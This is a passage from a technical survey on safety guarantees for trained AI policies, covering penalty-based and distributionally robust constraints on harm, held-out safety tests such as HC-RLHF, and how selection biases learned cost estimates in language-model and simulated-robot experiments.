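*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cutoff with a penalty for harm. It scores each answer by its reward minus λ times its estimated harm, and sets λ to keep the *average* estimated harm within a limit. With λ = 1 in the example with normal noise, about 6% of winners would be unsafe and a safe winner would have an average reward of 2.3. The strict cutoff does better on both measures.

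In reinforcement learning, harm can build up over many steps, so the developer also has to predict the consequences of each action. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (April 2026) computes worst-case values for its constraint over all environment models that are plausible given the data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a known safe policy whenever the harm so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future harm would reach a set limit. If the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, harm stays below the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

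### Limits on the probability of harm

A *chance constraint* limits how often an option may cause a violation, for example to 5% of cases. The distributionally robust version requires the limit to hold under every distribution in an ambiguity set. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − a, then with at least that probability every option that passes meets the limit under the true distribution.

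For a Wasserstein ball, the adversary turns safe observations into violations by moving them, starting with the ones closest to the limit. To break a constraint that allows a share ε of violations, it must move more than that share. With N observations and radius θ, the robust constraint therefore holds if

(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances to a violation) ≥ θ

Suppose an option has 100 recorded harm levels, the limit is 10, and the five highest levels are 9.5, 9, 8.5, 8 and 7. Their distances to the limit add up to 8. Dividing by 100 gives 0.08, the largest radius at which the option passes. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the classical chance constraint, which here only checks that at most five recorded levels exceed the limit. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein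 Balls* (2022) studies the same robust constraint.

For a chi-squared ball of radius η, if p is the observed share of violations, the worst-case probability is

p + √(η p(1 − p))

or 1 if this is larger. With 1,000 observations, η = 2.71/1,000 and a limit of 5%, an option passes with at most 39 observed violations. The formula fails when there are none, because a chi-squared ball gives no probability to outcomes missing from the data. The KL ball with its arguments exchanged, which Van Parys and colleagues derived, avoids this. With no observed violations, its worst-case probability is 1 − e^(−r), or 3% for r = 0.03.

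Wachi and colleagues prove an inequality of the same form for the optimizer's own effect. It bounds how often the final policy gives an unsafe answer, based on the share p of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter and the chi-squared divergence η of the final policy from the reference policy restricted to passing answers. With p = 0.55%, the final policy gives an unsafe answer at most 8% of the time if η is 1, and at most 24% if η is 10. Always picking the best of 907 passing answers gives a divergence of about 450, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

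They therefore apply a chi-squared penalty when choosing among the answers that pass the filter, much as Huang and colleagues did without a filter. With the Beaver reward model, this kept the share of unsafe answers closer to what a random choice among them would give. With Skywork, it gave 8.7% unsafe answers at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for plain selection, because it weakened a ranking that happened to favour safe answers. The penalty limits how much selection can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't identify those mistakes.

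### A final test on held-out data

Another approach lets the developer choose a model by any method, then tests that one model on data that played no part in the choice. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this approach in a method called HC-RLHF. If the model's answers to m held-out prompts have an average estimated harm c̄ with standard deviation s, the model passes if

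c̄ + t × s/√m ≤ limit

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.65 for δ = 5% and a large m). Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". If the average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large m, the probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most δ. An ordinary bound for one option is enough here, because the test data did not influence which model reached the test.

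This does not mean that a model that passes is safe with probability 1 − δ. Suppose 90% of the models that reach the test slightly exceed the limit and pass 5% of the time, while the other 10% are safe and pass half the time. Then 47% of the models that pass exceed the limit.

Repeating the test until a model passes invalidates the guarantee. If 20 unsafe models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time. A developer who plans up to 20 attempts can restore the 5% guarantee by testing each model at δ/20 = 0.25%, which raises t from about 1.65 to 2.81. If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, the kth attempt can use δ/(k(k + 1)), since these values add up to δ. If the developer sees more than a pass or fail, each later attempt also needs fresh data, because detailed results make it possible to fit the next model to the test.

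The measured result of an accepted option is also too favourable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that appear to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The change appears to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

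### Experiments with learned cost models

HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on judgments of harmfulness, then maximizes reward subject to a limit on average cost. To make passing the final test more likely, HC-RLHF trains with a stricter constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K is four times the usual t-test factor for a training batch plus twice the factor for the test data. Penalizing the standard deviation is equivalent to DRO with a small chi-squared ball, so this is a form of DRO over prompts and answers.

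In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the runs were independent, this rules out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence. But every model passed the final test, so these runs do not show whether the test would reject a model that exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also tried each of five cost limits once with a 3-billion-parameter model. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

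The stricter constraint did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55 and less helpful on 30. It also judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

The guarantee covers only the learned cost. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the held-out test underrates it too. The limit is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences between costs, so nothing in the training data ties a cost of 0 to the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

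*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of learned cost. One version focuses on the average of the highest costs. It is closely related to DRO, because the average over the worst tenth of answers equals the worst-case average when an adversary may multiply any answer's probability by up to ten. The learned cost model classified 97% of this version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but this version won fewer comparisons on reward. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated it less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

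Simulated robots provide a better test because researchers know the true cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained robots to reach goals, push objects and press buttons while avoiding hazards. They learned the cost from comparisons between runs and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. Accidents often lead to further accidents, so a few runs have very high true costs. The standard Bradley-Terry model tends not to capture these extremes and to underestimate the average cost. Li and colleagues added a "dead zone", which pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs well above the limit.

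The table gives the average true cost and reward over five training runs. RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe.

| Cost used in training | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: reward | Button: cost (limit 40) | Button: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.70 | 23.50 | 36.17 | 4.77 | 38.25 | 8.96 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 26.97 | 24.26 | 41.85 | 4.09 | 50.78 | 9.01 |
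| With dead zone | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 | 37.51 | 8.73 |
| RLSF | 8.20 | 5.78 | 20.05 | 1.07 | 4.26 | −2.01 |

The standard model exceeded the limits by 20 to 35%, while the dead zone met all three limits. Compared with training on the true cost, the dead zone lost almost no reward on Goal, 3% on Button and 33% on Push. RLSF overestimated costs and lost at least three quarters of the reward on every task.

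Besides using the dead zone, the full method collected new labels on the policy's own runs during training. Without the new labels, the average cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limits. The old labels covered the new policy's behaviour poorly.

Selection can also bias cost estimates during training. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that when an algorithm repeatedly picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, the optimizer's curse makes its cost estimates too low. They compared the estimates of two standard algorithms with averages over 1,000 simulated episodes and found that both algorithms consistently underestimated the costs. Their remedy raises the estimated cost of situations similar to earlier unsafe ones. It reduced violations while keeping rewards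 similar to those of other methods. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

Other recent methods also use pessimistic cost estimates. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, likewise blame biased cost estimates for violations and combine conservative estimates with limits on exploration. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train policies on recorded data alone and report that they consistently met cost limits. Both methods change several parts of training at once, so their results don't show how much pessimism contributed.

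No published study appears to isolate DRO's effect on selection bias in safety estimates. The language model experiments with robust constraints do not measure true harm, and the robot experiments that do measure it use corrections other than DRO. One could test the effect directly by training the same policy with and without a robust constraint on the same learned cost, then comparing estimated with true harm at equal reward.
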